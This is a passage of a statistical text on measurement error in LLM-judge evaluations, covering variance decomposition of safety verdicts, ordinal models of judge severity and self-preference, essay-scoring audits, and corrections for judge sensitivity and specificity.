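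Stable estimates are useful when each attempt is expensive, but a tight prior can make estimates more stable and less accurate. Suppose the true effect of effort is 0.4 logits and a small sample estimates it with a standard error of 0.6. A prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 multiplies the estimate by 0.09/(0.09 + 0.36), or 0.2. Across repeated small samples, the estimates would vary a fifth as much, but they would average 0.08 logits, a fifth of the true effect. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the multiplier is 0.74, so the estimates would average 0.29 logits and vary about a quarter less. An evaluator with little data can check whether the prior is too tight by refitting with a wider one and by simulating data with a known effect to see whether the analysis recovers it.

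## Three LLM judges grading the safety of the same responses

A program can score GAIA and MMLU-Pro against answer keys, but there is no key for whether a chatbot's reply to a question about weapons is safe. Safety evaluators therefore need raters, and they often use LLM judges. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how much the verdict on a response depends on which judge grades it and how the evaluator asks. The responses come from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the non-profit MLCommons, which funded Messing's salary.

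Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) graded 141 responses in 12 hazard categories as safe or unsafe. Each judge graded each response eight times under every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls (141 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 8). Each item had only one response, so the eight repeats regrade the same text and can't be used to measure how the system's own answers vary. Of all the verdicts, 94.2% were "safe".

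### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced *generalizability theory* in 1963 for educational and psychological measurement. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, but also on the examiner, the essay question and the day. The last three sources of variation are called *facets*. A *generalizability study* crosses the facets and estimates a variance component for each facet and each interaction. A *decision study* then uses those components to project the error of designs that nobody has run. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies both steps to human and LLM examiners in a Chinese language exam.

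The decision study divides each component in the same way as the variance formula in the first section. With n items, J judges, W wordings and R repeats at one temperature, and leaving out some small terms, the variance of the average safe rate is:

V(item)/n + V(item×judge)/(nJ) + V(wording)/W + V(item×wording)/(nW) + V(repeat)/(nJWR)

The terms that belong in the sum depend on the decision. A strict wording lowers every system's safe rate. This matters when deciding whether one system clears a threshold such as 80%, but it cancels when deciding which of two systems, graded with the same wording, is safer. Generalizability theory calls the error in the first decision *absolute* and the error in the second *relative*. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) applies the same distinction to patients. Its relative error contains only the interactions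 that involve the patient, and its absolute error adds everything else. Five crossed factors produce 31 effects to sort this way, so a rule is helpful.

### What the judges disagreed about

The interaction between item and judge accounts for 43.9% of the variance in Messing's safety data. Prompt wording and temperature each account for less than 5%. The table gives the shares after removing the fixed differences between judges and between temperatures, which raises the interaction's share slightly. The last column comes from a second analysis on the logit scale.

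| Component | Share, linear scale (%) | Share, logit scale (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Item×judge | 44.2 | 87.0 |
| Repeat gradings | 28.5 | 1.8 |
| Items within a hazard category | 17.9 | 7.2 |
| Hazard categories | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Item×wording | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Everything else | 1.2 | 1.2 |

An item×judge interaction can occur even when judges are equally lenient overall, as these judges nearly were. Suppose two judges each fail eight of the 141 responses, with no overlap. Their safe rates are identical, but they disagree about 16 responses. Each judge may also give the same verdict when asked again or given reworded instructions, so an evaluator who uses only one of them would see stable results and no sign of the disagreement.

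A yes-or-no score that averages 94.2% has a variance of 0.942 × 0.058, or about 0.055. In absolute terms, the interaction variance is then about 0.024, which is a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

The interaction's effect on a comparison between two systems is less clear. In the first section's general equation, the item×rater term cancels when both systems answer the same items. But Messing's "item" is a test prompt together with one system's response, so the comparison cancels only the judges' disagreement about the prompt (for example, if one judge objects to any medical advice), not their disagreement about the particular response. The design cannot separate the two, and Messing lists the interaction between judge and system under test as something the analysis does not yet capture.

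### Projecting other designs

The cheapest design is one judge, one wording and one grading per response. Messing projects that three wordings with three judges would cut the error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full set of five wordings, three judges and eight repeats costs 120 times as much as the cheapest design and cuts the error by only 3% more.

The 49% reduction must refer to variance, which means the standard error falls by about 29%. Putting the linear shares into the formula by hand gives a reduction in variance of between 40% and 61%, depending on whether the 12 hazard categories count as a sample of possible hazards. No treatment of the categories halves the standard error.

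The same arithmetic shows why the returns vanish. Leave the hazard categories aside as a separate term and count them as ordinary differences between items. Before the division by 141, the nine-call design has these contributions left, in percent of the variance of a single verdict:

- 22.1 from differences between items
- 14.7 from item×judge (44.2/3)
- 1.3 from item×wording (4.0/3)
- 3.2 from repeat gradings (28.5/9)

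More wordings and repeats can reduce only the last two lines, which are 4.5 out of 41.3. Messing projects that adding five repeats to the full design would lower the variance by less than 0.1%, while using a single judge would raise it by 106%. Doubling the number of items would lower it by 38.7%. The reduction would be 50% if every term were divided by the number of items, so a bit under a quarter of the full design's variance comes from terms that more items of the same kind would not reduce.

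Grading 141 responses nine times each takes 1,269 calls. If the evaluator used those calls to grade 1,269 different responses once each, with judges and wordings assigned at random, the variance calculated from the four components above would be 98.8/1,269 instead of 41.3/141, or roughly a quarter as large. Adding items reduces the contribution of every component, including the item×judge interaction. The crossed design is needed to estimate the components, but once the evaluator has them, grading every response nine times only makes sense if new test prompts are expensive or if individual verdicts matter, for example because someone will act on each flagged response.

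For the full design, the standard error of the safe rate is 1.4 percentage points and the 95% interval is 94.2% ± 2.8. The minimum detectable effect against a fixed threshold is 3.9 points. For comparing two versions of a system, each with its own 141 responses, it is about 5.5 points if their errors are independent, so an unsafe rate of 5.8% would have to nearly double to be detected. Pairing responses by test prompt would make smaller differences detectable, but we can't estimate how much smaller from these data.

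Messing also used ratings of political ideology to test whether a small pilot can replace the full study. A pilot with 30 items and three wordings cost $16, and the full run cost $75. For judges who chose between two responses, the pilot's projection came within 5.8% of the variance in the full run. For ratings from 1 to 5, the projection was 25.5% too low because the software estimated several small variance components as zero. Mandujano Reyes ran into the same problem, called a singular fit. The pilot was a subset of the full data, so a pilot with newly collected data would probably do somewhat worse.

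### The same interaction at 87%

The linear analysis codes verdicts as zeros and ones and splits up their variance. The interaction's share is 44% in that analysis and 87% on the logit scale. Messing attributes the increase to nearly every verdict being "safe", because logits stretch differences near 100%. For example, pass rates of 99% and 99.9% are 2.3 logits apart.

I think the size of the shift has another cause. A logistic model has no free parameter for the noise in a single verdict, so analysts conventionally set its variance to π²/3, or 3.29. If 3.29 is 1.8% of the total variance, the total is about 183 and the interaction's 87% share is about 159. That is a standard deviation of 12.6 logits, or odds of about 300,000 to 1. Each judge graded each response 120 times, and even 120 identical verdicts only show that the other verdict has a probability below roughly 2.5%, which puts the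 logit beyond 3.7. The estimate of how far beyond depends mostly on the bell curve that the model assumes. The 87% is therefore a sign that each judge almost always gives the same verdict on a given response, and I would not read it as a measurement of how strongly the judges disagree.

Messing concludes that the ranking of the components is the same on both scales. This holds only if one leaves out the repeat gradings, which are the second-largest component on the linear scale and near the bottom on the logit scale. In the ideology comparisons, the top position changes too:

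| Component | Linear scale (%) | Logit scale (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat gradings | 39.8 | 19.1 |
| Item×judge | 37.8 | 37.5 |
| Items within a category | 16.7 | 33.0 |

A claim that something is "the largest source of error" must therefore specify both the scale and the study design. An evaluator who will report a safe rate in percentage points should plan with the linear shares, because the decision study projects the error of that rate. The design matters because the shares describe the variance of a single verdict. In an average over many items, a tiny component such as wording can contribute more error than the interaction, as the rater term did in the first section's example.

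### How far naive errors fall short

Most evaluators who use an LLM judge pick one judge, one wording and one temperature, and report the usual standard error over items, which Messing calls the naive standard error. The safety data contain 45 such configurations (5 × 3 × 3). For each, Messing compared the naive error with the error that the decision study projects for a single configuration, and checked whether each 95% interval contained the average over all 45. Messing also made this comparison for the ideology ratings and for 200 MMLU questions, which the three models answered and which were scored with an answer key.

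| Data | Naive error too small by (%) | Coverage of naive interval (%) | Coverage of corrected interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate safety | 43 | 80 | 93 |
| MMLU | 57 | 93 | 93 |
| Ideology ratings | 41 | 49 | 93 |

A later revision of the paper puts the shortfall for the safety and ideology data higher, at 53% to 70%.

The MMLU row looks odd because its naive error is the furthest off, yet its naive intervals cover the target as often as the corrected ones. If the corrected error were the true spread of the estimate around the target, an interval 43% as wide would cover the target only 60% of the time. Messing points out that wording made little difference for two of the three systems. The choice of target also matters. The target is the average over configurations on the *same items*, so chance in which items are in the benchmark cannot cause a miss, even though naive intervals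 allow for it. For a claim about new items, naive intervals would have lower coverage than in the table. For safety, the same calculation gives 74% coverage for an interval 57% as wide as it should be, compared with the 80% that Messing observed.

An 80% success rate across only 45 configurations means that 36 intervals succeeded and nine failed. Intervals for the 15 configurations that share a judge also tend to succeed or fail together, so the exact percentages are much less reliable than the direction of the result.

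Adding items does not fix the problem and can make it worse. Messing graded 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses, and drew samples of different sizes. Naive intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 matches per sample, but coverage fell to 78% with 2,000. This happens because a larger sample narrows the interval around the average that one judge gives with one wording, and that average is slightly off.

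### The reliability of nine averaged coders

Averaging raters is the usual way to make ratings more reliable, and an older formula shows how much it helps. In an audit of propaganda, Messing had nine people code 50 responses to questions about state institutions. Single coders agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The formula gives a reliability of 0.85 for the average of all nine.

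These numbers are consistent. Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that comes from real differences between the responses. If that share is r for one coder, the remaining 1 − r is error. Averaging k coders leaves the real differences alone and divides the error by k:

reliability of the average = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The right-hand side is the Spearman-Brown formula. With r = 0.39 and k = 9 it gives 3.51/4.12, or 0.85. Three such coders would reach 0.66, and it takes seven to pass 0.8.

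The formula assumes that each additional rating has independent error. Repeat gradings by one LLM judge strongly violate this assumption. On the safety data, a single verdict has a reliability of about 22.1/98.8, or 0.22, and the formula gives 0.72 for nine verdicts. But when one judge grades the response nine times with the same wording, averaging reduces only the repeat noise, not the interaction, so the reliability is 22.1/(22.1 + 44.2 + 4.0 + 3.2), or 0.30. Three judges with many wordings and repeats reach about 0.6, and a reliability of 0.8 would take eight judges.

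High reliability also does not make the average correct. According to *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), variance components describe how much LLM verdicts vary, but the accuracy of a vote among them also depends on how often they split evenly and whether they lean towards the right answer. In the propaganda audit, averaging over LLM judges and temperatures raised agreement with the human majority from 76.3% to 80.2%. The gain was modest because averaging cannot remove an error that the judges share. In the third of responses with the smallest spread between LLM verdicts, the LLM verdict matched the human majority every time, compared with 54.6% of the time in the third with the largest spread. An evaluator could use that spread to decide which responses a person should read.

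### Three chosen judges

The main objection to the whole analysis is that a variance component for judges describes a population of judges, but Messing chose three by hand from three companies instead of sampling them at random. The judges also differ in size and capability, so the interaction might only show that a weaker judge misreads some responses.

Messing responds by dropping each judge in turn and refitting the model to the remaining pair. The interaction's share stays between 33% and 45%, so no single judge produces it. This reasonably addresses the concern about one bad judge, but not the concern about sampling, because all three pairs come from the same three judges.

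A second check goes further. Messing had nine judges, in three panels of three, grade the same 24 AILuminate responses:

| Panel | Item×judge (%) | Items within a category (%) | Judges' overall levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 23.8 | 49.8 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.6 | 17.2 | 4.0 |
| Three open-weight models | 28.3 | 46.9 | 0.3 |

Messing thinks this refutes the idea that the interaction only reflects differences in capability, since it is largest among the most capable judges. It is good evidence that better judges do not eliminate the disagreement. But these are percentages of three different totals, so a larger share may not be a larger amount, and with 24 responses, a few contested ones could decide the result. In the first row, the original judges' interaction share is 24% on these 24 responses, compared with 44% on 141 responses. The share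 depends on the items about as much as on the judges, and in two of the three panels it isn't the largest component.

The last column matters most for the objection. Messing treats the judges' overall levels as fixed, so differences between them do not enter the projected error. They would enter it if the second panel were treated as a sample of possible judges. With a total variance of 0.055, as on the 141 responses, the 4.0% component would then add 2.7 points to the standard error of a three-judge average, however many items the judges grade. The 60.6% component would add only 0.9 points with 141 items.

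Messing's analysis takes the item as the thing to be measured, but a benchmark is supposed to measure systems. For systems, the main concern is the system×judge interaction, a source of error that more items cannot reduce. Anand (2026) examines this problem in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, where nine judges scored 42 systems from 0 to 5 on items from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, and on three other item sets. Anand then calculated the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems, a coefficient between 0 and 1 for which 0.8 is conventionally good enough. With one judge and unlimited items, the coefficient reaches 0.600 on MT-Bench. This limit rises to 0.798 if Anand leaves out a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. None of the four item sets reaches 0.8 when the limit is estimated from all nine judges, but three do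 when it is estimated from the remaining six. Whether a benchmark passes can therefore depend on the choice of judges, yet Anand found no published work that defines the population of judges its claims are about.

Anand's figures also give a measured value for the system×rater component. With unlimited items and one judge from the panel of nine, the gap between two systems must exceed 0.40 to 1.09 points to be significant, depending on the item set. This implies that a judge's bias for or against a particular system has a standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.39 points, or 3% to 8% of the scale, compared with the 2% in the first section's invented example. Asking judges to choose between two responses nearly removes this component, though a system then wins 8.6 percentage points more often when it is shown first than when it is shown second.

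At the benchmarks' usual item counts, Anand's thresholds for a significant gap range from 0.41 to 1.24 points, and the corresponding minimum detectable effects range from 0.59 to 1.77 points. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers is 0.28 points.

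## Measuring bias in LLM judges that give ordered scores

Many LLM judges score answers on a scale instead of labelling them safe or unsafe. Anand's nine judges, for example, gave scores from 0 to 5. Analysts usually average such scores, which assumes that the steps between them are equal, but the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian model that keeps the scores as ordered categories and estimates the systems' quality and the judges' biases together. The UK AI Security Institute, which produced the paper, says in its summary, *LLM judges on trial*, that the model's main advantage is flexibility, because analysts can add a term for each bias they suspect.

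### The ordered logistic likelihood

The ordered logistic likelihood assumes that each answer has a position on a continuous hidden scale, which *cutpoints* divide into the visible scores. A 1-to-5 scale has four cutpoints, c₁ to c₄. The probability of a score of j or lower is:

logit P(score ≤ j) = cⱼ − φ

Here φ is the sum of the effects of the system, the judge and anything else in the equation. With invented cutpoints at −3, −1.5, 0 and 1.5, an answer with φ = 0 has an 18% chance of getting a 5, and an answer with φ = 1 has a 38% chance. The software estimates the cutpoints along with the effects. Adding the same amount to φ and all the cutpoints doesn't change the predictions, so Dubois and colleagues set the scale's position with a tight prior on the first cutpoint. In their simulated example with a ten-point rubric, the widest category covers 1.82 logits and the narrowest 0.62, so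 one point represents about three times as much improvement in one part of the scale as in another.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018) warned that treating such scores as plain numbers can create effects or hide them. Suppose one judge is harsher than another by exactly one logit, for every answer, and system A (φ = 3) is better than system B (φ = 0). With the invented cutpoints, the average scores are:

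| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 4.76 | 3.45 |
| Harsh judge | 4.47 | 2.85 |
| Difference | 0.29 | 0.60 |

The harsh judge lowers B's average score by 0.60 points and A's by only 0.29, because A's scores are clustered near the top of the scale. An analyst who subtracts averages would conclude that the harsh judge favours A, although neither judge favours either system. If the harsh judge and system A came from the same company, this would look like self-preference.

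Averaging scores can also hide a real difference between systems. Suppose system C's answers have φ = 2, while system D's are typically better (φ = 3.5) but vary twice as much. Both systems average 4.47, but D gets a 5 for 73% of its answers, compared with 62% for C. D also gets a 1 or 2 more often (7.6% against 2.9%), which may matter more if low scores mean dangerous answers. The equations in *Skewed Score* use the same spread for every system, so they probably would not detect this difference either. A posterior predictive check on each system's share of low scores would reveal the problem, which could be fixed by giving each system its own spread parameter.

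### Severity, self-preference and length

Dubois and colleagues follow a fictional researcher who compares two systems on 50 open-ended questions. She and an LLM judge both score all 100 answers from 1 to 10, and the equation is:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system

The grader variable is +1 for the LLM judge and −1 for the human, so the difference in severity is 2β₁. The gap between the systems is likewise 2β₂. In the example, the LLM judge is harsher than the human and system A is better than system B, and both 95% credible intervals exclude zero. Dubois and colleagues show the estimated effects only in plots. They simulated all the data in the paper, so the results demonstrate the method but are not evidence about how biased real judges are.

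The equation has no term for the item or the answer, so it treats the 200 scores as independent even though both graders read the same 100 answers. With one score per answer and 50 answers per system, the standard error of the gap is about 0.36 logits, so the minimum detectable effect is about one logit, or 0.6 points in the middle of the invented 1-to-5 scale. Adding an item effect would lower this minimum somewhat.

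Dubois and colleagues suggest treating a difference in severity as negligible if the whole credible interval lies within ±0.18 logits. They apply these bounds to β₁, which is half of the difference, so a difference of up to 0.36 logits would pass. If the bounds were applied to the difference itself, passing would take about 770 independent scores from each grader, even with an observed difference of zero.

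Self-preference requires a term that depends on the combination of grader and system, β₃(grader, system). In the next example, one LLM judge belongs to the same model family as system A and another to the same family as system B. That judge A scores system A above system B is not enough to show bias, since A may simply be better. The relevant quantity is a difference of differences:

(judge A's score for A − judge A's score for B) − (human's score for A − human's score for B)

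The equation also contains separate effects for graders and systems, and only the priors determine the split between those effects and β₃. The difference of differences does not depend on that split. Dubois and colleagues see signs of self-preference but ask for more data, because the separate intervals partly overlap. Computing the difference of differences in every posterior draw would test self-preference more directly. Detecting self-preference takes more data than detecting a gap between systems. With 50 independent answers in each of the four combinations of grader and system, the minimum detectable self-preference is about 1.4 logits.

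With several graders of each type, the statistical model uses one distribution of severity for humans and another for LLM judges, and compares their means. The example has three graders of each type, too few to learn much about LLM judges in general. The fitted model can also explain poor agreement. In an example with four items, Krippendorff's alpha is below zero, meaning agreement is worse than chance. When Dubois and colleagues subtract each grader's severity and simulate the scores again, alpha rises substantially, so most of the disagreement comes from some graders scoring consistently higher or lower than others rather than from differences over particular answers.

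For pairwise choices, the likelihood is binomial and length enters as a difference:

logit P(first answer wins) = β₀ + pair of systems + grader + γ(grader) × (length of first − length of second)

If γ were 0.3 per 100 tokens, a system whose answers ran 200 tokens longer would win 65% of comparisons against an equally good rival. The slope is positive in the simulated data, particularly for the LLM judge. Dubois and colleagues infer that the judge prefers longer answers whatever their quality. The slope alone doesn't show this, because longer answers may contain more useful content. The difference between the LLM judge's slope and the human's is better evidence, if the human's preferences are the standard.

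Each pair of systems has its own parameter, which allows cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The more common Bradley–Terry model gives each system a single strength, so if A leads B by 0.4 logits and B leads C by 0.3, A must lead C by 0.7.

### An audit of twelve essay judges

Real scores show how large these biases can be. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on five criteria worth 200 points each. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each judge scored each essay three times, and Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses before collecting the scores. The analysis uses a many-facet Rasch model, a close relative of the ordered logistic:

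log(Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁) = essay quality − judge severity − criterion difficulty − repeat − step k

Pₖ is the probability of score k, so the model compares each score with the one just below it.

Severity was the largest judge effect. Relative to the human scores, the judges' averages ranged from 30 points higher (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points lower (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The judges' correlations with the human scores barely differed (0.47 to 0.56), because adding a constant to all of a judge's scores leaves its correlation unchanged. On the English essays, the two trained people who scored each set differed in severity by about 1% of the scale, while the LLM judges differed by 15% to 33%. Part of that contrast comes from comparing eleven judges with two people, but the standard deviation of severity was still 8 to 15 times as large among the judges. The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from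 online practice platforms rather than a trained panel, which affects the zero point for severity but not the 219-point range between judges.

When one judge grades both systems, constant severity cancels out of the comparison, but severity that depends on quality does not. On the Portuguese essays, judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. This compression would shrink the gap between a good system and a bad one. Much of it could be regression to the mean, since an essay with a very high human score probably had some luck with its human rater. To check, Sunkavalli sorted English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. The compression remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in another.

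*Halo* occurs when one overall impression influences the scores on several criteria. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria after removing what the statistical model explains. The average was 0.26 for the LLM judges, against 0.15 for trained people scoring different essays, just enough to pass the pre-registered threshold. A later check compared judges and people on the same essays and criteria, and no LLM judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two people. The same people's halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in the other, and Sunkavalli leaves open whether LLM judges show more halo than people.

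Halo reduces the information in a judge's scores, even if people have just as much of it. If the errors on five criteria have a correlation of 0.26, the five scores carry as much information as about 2.5 independent scores (5/(1 + 4 × 0.26)). Asking for each criterion's score in a separate call lowered the median halo of six cheap judges from 0.31 to 0.16.

A judge's reliability depends on what counts as error. When the coefficient measured whether a judge would repeat its own score, nine judges reached 0.80 with a single scoring and the other three with two. Calculated from Sunkavalli's variance components, the average of three scorings by one judge has a reliability of 0.96 by this measure. The figure falls to 0.77 if disagreement with other judges about particular essays and topics also counts as error, and to 0.63 if differences in overall severity count too. There was only one English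 set, out of four, on which even the best judge came closer to a trained person's scores than a second trained person did.

New versions of a judge also changed the scores:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Change in agreement with human scores (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
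| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

The agreement measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. An evaluator who graded an old system with Sonnet 4.5 and its update with Sonnet 4.6 would see scores fall by 133 points even if the answers were identical. Regrading the old answers with the new judge avoids this. If the provider may change the judge without notice, the evaluator can rescore a fixed set of answers at intervals to detect shifts. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift needed about 100.

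Human scores for 100 essays can be used to estimate each judge's average offset and correct for severity. Subtracting the offset reduced a judge's typical error on other essays from 191 to 160 points, so most of the error was specific to particular essays. The offset has to be estimated with the same rubric the judge will use, because rewording the rubric did not preserve the order of the judges' severities in English, although it largely did in Portuguese.

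### Correcting an observed rate of harmful answers

For yes-or-no verdicts, two numbers describe a judge's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it passes. If the true harmful rate is θ, the observed rate is:

observed = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

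θ = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, observed flag rates of 8% and 10% become 0.03/0.85 = 3.5% and 0.05/0.85 = 5.9% after correction. More than half of the first system's flags are false alarms. The correction divides both the gap and its standard error by 0.85, so the gap grows from 2.0 to 2.4 points but its significance doesn't change. This holds whenever the judge's error rates are known and are the same for both systems.

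This no longer holds if the judge errs differently on the two systems. In each row below, sensitivity is 0.90 and the specificity for system A is 0.95:

| Specificity for B | Observed A (%) | Observed B (%) | True A (%) | True B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.93 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.97 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 5.9 |

A two-point change in specificity can create the whole difference or remove it. Sensitivity has much less effect when harm is rare. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 for B would reduce B's observed rate by only 0.6 points.

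Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule. A judge's net error on one system is its false alarms minus its misses, each as a share of all answers, and the observed gap between two systems is off by the difference between their net errors. Crayton tested this on prompts instead of systems. Six language models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and a follow-up message either asked them to reconsider or expressed confidence in their knowledge. According to an automatic scorer, expressing confidence raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points. According to a second LLM, which Crayton used as the reference, the rise on the same 300 pairs of answers was 2.3 points, with an interval from −3.2 to 7.8. In a separate audit, the scorer's overall F1 (a common accuracy measure) was 0.916, but its false-alarm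 rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% between prompts. With only 48 answers per prompt, those differences could be due to chance, and no person checked the reference labels.

A judge can also err differently on different systems. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrate systems less accurate than themselves because they accept wrong answers that they would also have given. The effect is strongest for systems from the judge's own provider.

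Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that applying the same correction to two systems can make a judge's error larger. According to the answer key, Gemma 3 12B beat Qwen 2.5 7B by 4.8 points on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma appeared to be 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems, the deficit grew to 33.0 points, with an interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The correction divides the observed gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers (12.7/0.38 ≈ 33). For Gemma's answers it was only 0.09, which means the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

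### What human labels add

Correcting each system separately requires human labels for answers from both. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a variance for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty about the judge. With n judged answers, and human labels on m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless ones, it is:

[observed × (1 − observed)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

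Suppose the judge grades 2,000 answers from each system, and people label 500 harmless and 100 harmful answers. If the labels apply to both systems, errors in the estimated specificity cancel almost completely from the gap between them. The corrected gap of 2.4 points then has a standard error of 1.1 points (p = 0.03). If each system has its own 600 labels, the standard error is 1.9 points (p = 0.21) and the minimum detectable effect is 5.3 points. The smaller standard error requires that the labels apply to both systems, and Fiedler's example shows that they may not.

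Most of the extra uncertainty comes from specificity, because a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to the 95% of answers that are harmless. The human labels may then be more useful as direct measurements of harm. Fiedler recommends PPI++, an estimator that starts from them:

estimate = human rate on labelled answers + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

The analyst chooses λ to minimise the variance, and it approaches zero for a useless judge, which leaves the human average. For the running example, assume that people label a random sample from each system and that judge verdicts are free and unlimited. Detecting the 2.4-point gap with 80% probability would then take about this many human labels per system:

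| Method | Human labels per system |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1,270 |
| Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections | 1,940 |
| PPI++ | 760 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues find that this comparison depends on the true rate and on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and rare harms with a 5% false-alarm rate are an unfavourable case. However, the correction remains valid when the labelled answers have a different mix of right and wrong from the test answers, provided the judge's error rates stay the same, whereas PPI++ can be biased. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

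Crayton tried both a correction and direct relabelling on another pair of prompts. The correction, based on 48 audited answers per prompt, gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Relabelling all 300 pairs with the reference LLM gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. Labels are often better used on a particular comparison that matters than on a general estimate of the judge's accuracy.

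A Bayesian analyst can also make an intermediate assumption, that each system has its own error rates, drawn from a common distribution. If specificity varies between systems with a standard deviation of one percentage point, this variation alone adds about 1.6 points to the standard error of the gap when the labels come from other systems. Judging more answers cannot reduce this contribution, which is another form of the system×rater term in the general equation.

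### How many random slopes to keep

A model that lets a judge's leniency vary by system includes a random slope, so the dispute between Barr and colleagues and *Parsimonious Mixed Models* applies here too. The argument for simpler models is that unnecessary slopes reduce power and can make the fit unstable. In practice, analysts often remove slopes because the software reports a failure to converge, meaning its search for the best estimates did not settle.

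Eager and Roy (2017), in *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible*, tested whether a convergence failure shows that a random slope is unnecessary. They simulated data in which every slope varied and fitted the correct model. Convergence failures were rare in nearly balanced experiments with 24 subjects, but much more common when the number of observations differed widely between conditions. Bayesian versions with priors on all the parameters removed nearly all the failures. A convergence warning is therefore a poor reason to drop a slope. Evaluators can avoid some of the problem by giving every system the same items and the same number of attempts.

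A meta-analysis of automatic scoring shows how much the choice can matter. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, collected 890 results in which language models scored children's short answers to ten questions, and asked which features of a model predicted agreement with human scores. Hardy fitted the same predictors with several sets of random effects:

| Random effects | Larger models | GPT-style models |
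|---|---|---|
| Question; each combination of study, model and training method | −0.07 [−0.12, −0.02] | −0.33 [−0.49, −0.14] |
| Question, study, model, training method | +0.07 [0.01, 0.13] | −0.46 [−0.78, 0.05] |
| The same, plus two-way interactions | +0.05 [0.01, 0.10] | −0.40 [−0.70, 0.03] |
| Question slopes for study, model and training method | +0.06 [0.03, 0.09] | −0.14 [−0.31, 0.04] |
| The same question slopes, Bayesian fit | +0.06 [0.03, 0.10] | −0.37 [−0.58, −0.14] |

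The coefficient for model size changes from significantly negative to significantly positive. This change comes from giving studies, models and training methods their own random intercepts, not from the slopes. One plausible explanation is that many of the small models were trained on the specific questions while many of the large ones were only prompted, so the first analysis partly compared training methods.

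The results in the second column depend on the question slopes. GPT-style models, which process text from left to right, agree less with people than models that read the whole answer at once. With question slopes, the estimated deficit in agreement falls from 0.40 to 0.14 in the conventional fit and is 0.37 in the Bayesian fit. Only the Bayesian interval excludes zero. Hardy bases the main conclusion on the Bayesian fit, but cautions that only the direction of the coefficients is reliable.

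Hardy prefers the question slopes as the most conservative choice, but AIC and BIC, the usual criteria for comparing fits, favour the simpler model with two-way interactions. The full version needs a 10 × 10 covariance matrix for each of three factors, or 165 variances and covariances from 890 results, so its estimates depend heavily on the priors. Both sides of the dispute are partly right, because the results do differ from question to question, but there are too few of them to describe every pattern in those differences.

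Comparing two systems is much simpler because the system×item slope adds only one variance component. The data usually determine it well when there are repeated attempts at a few hundred shared items. Three judges are too few to determine the variance of the system×judge slope well, but earlier measurements such as Anand's can supply a prior for it.

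## Human raters who disagree about what is safe

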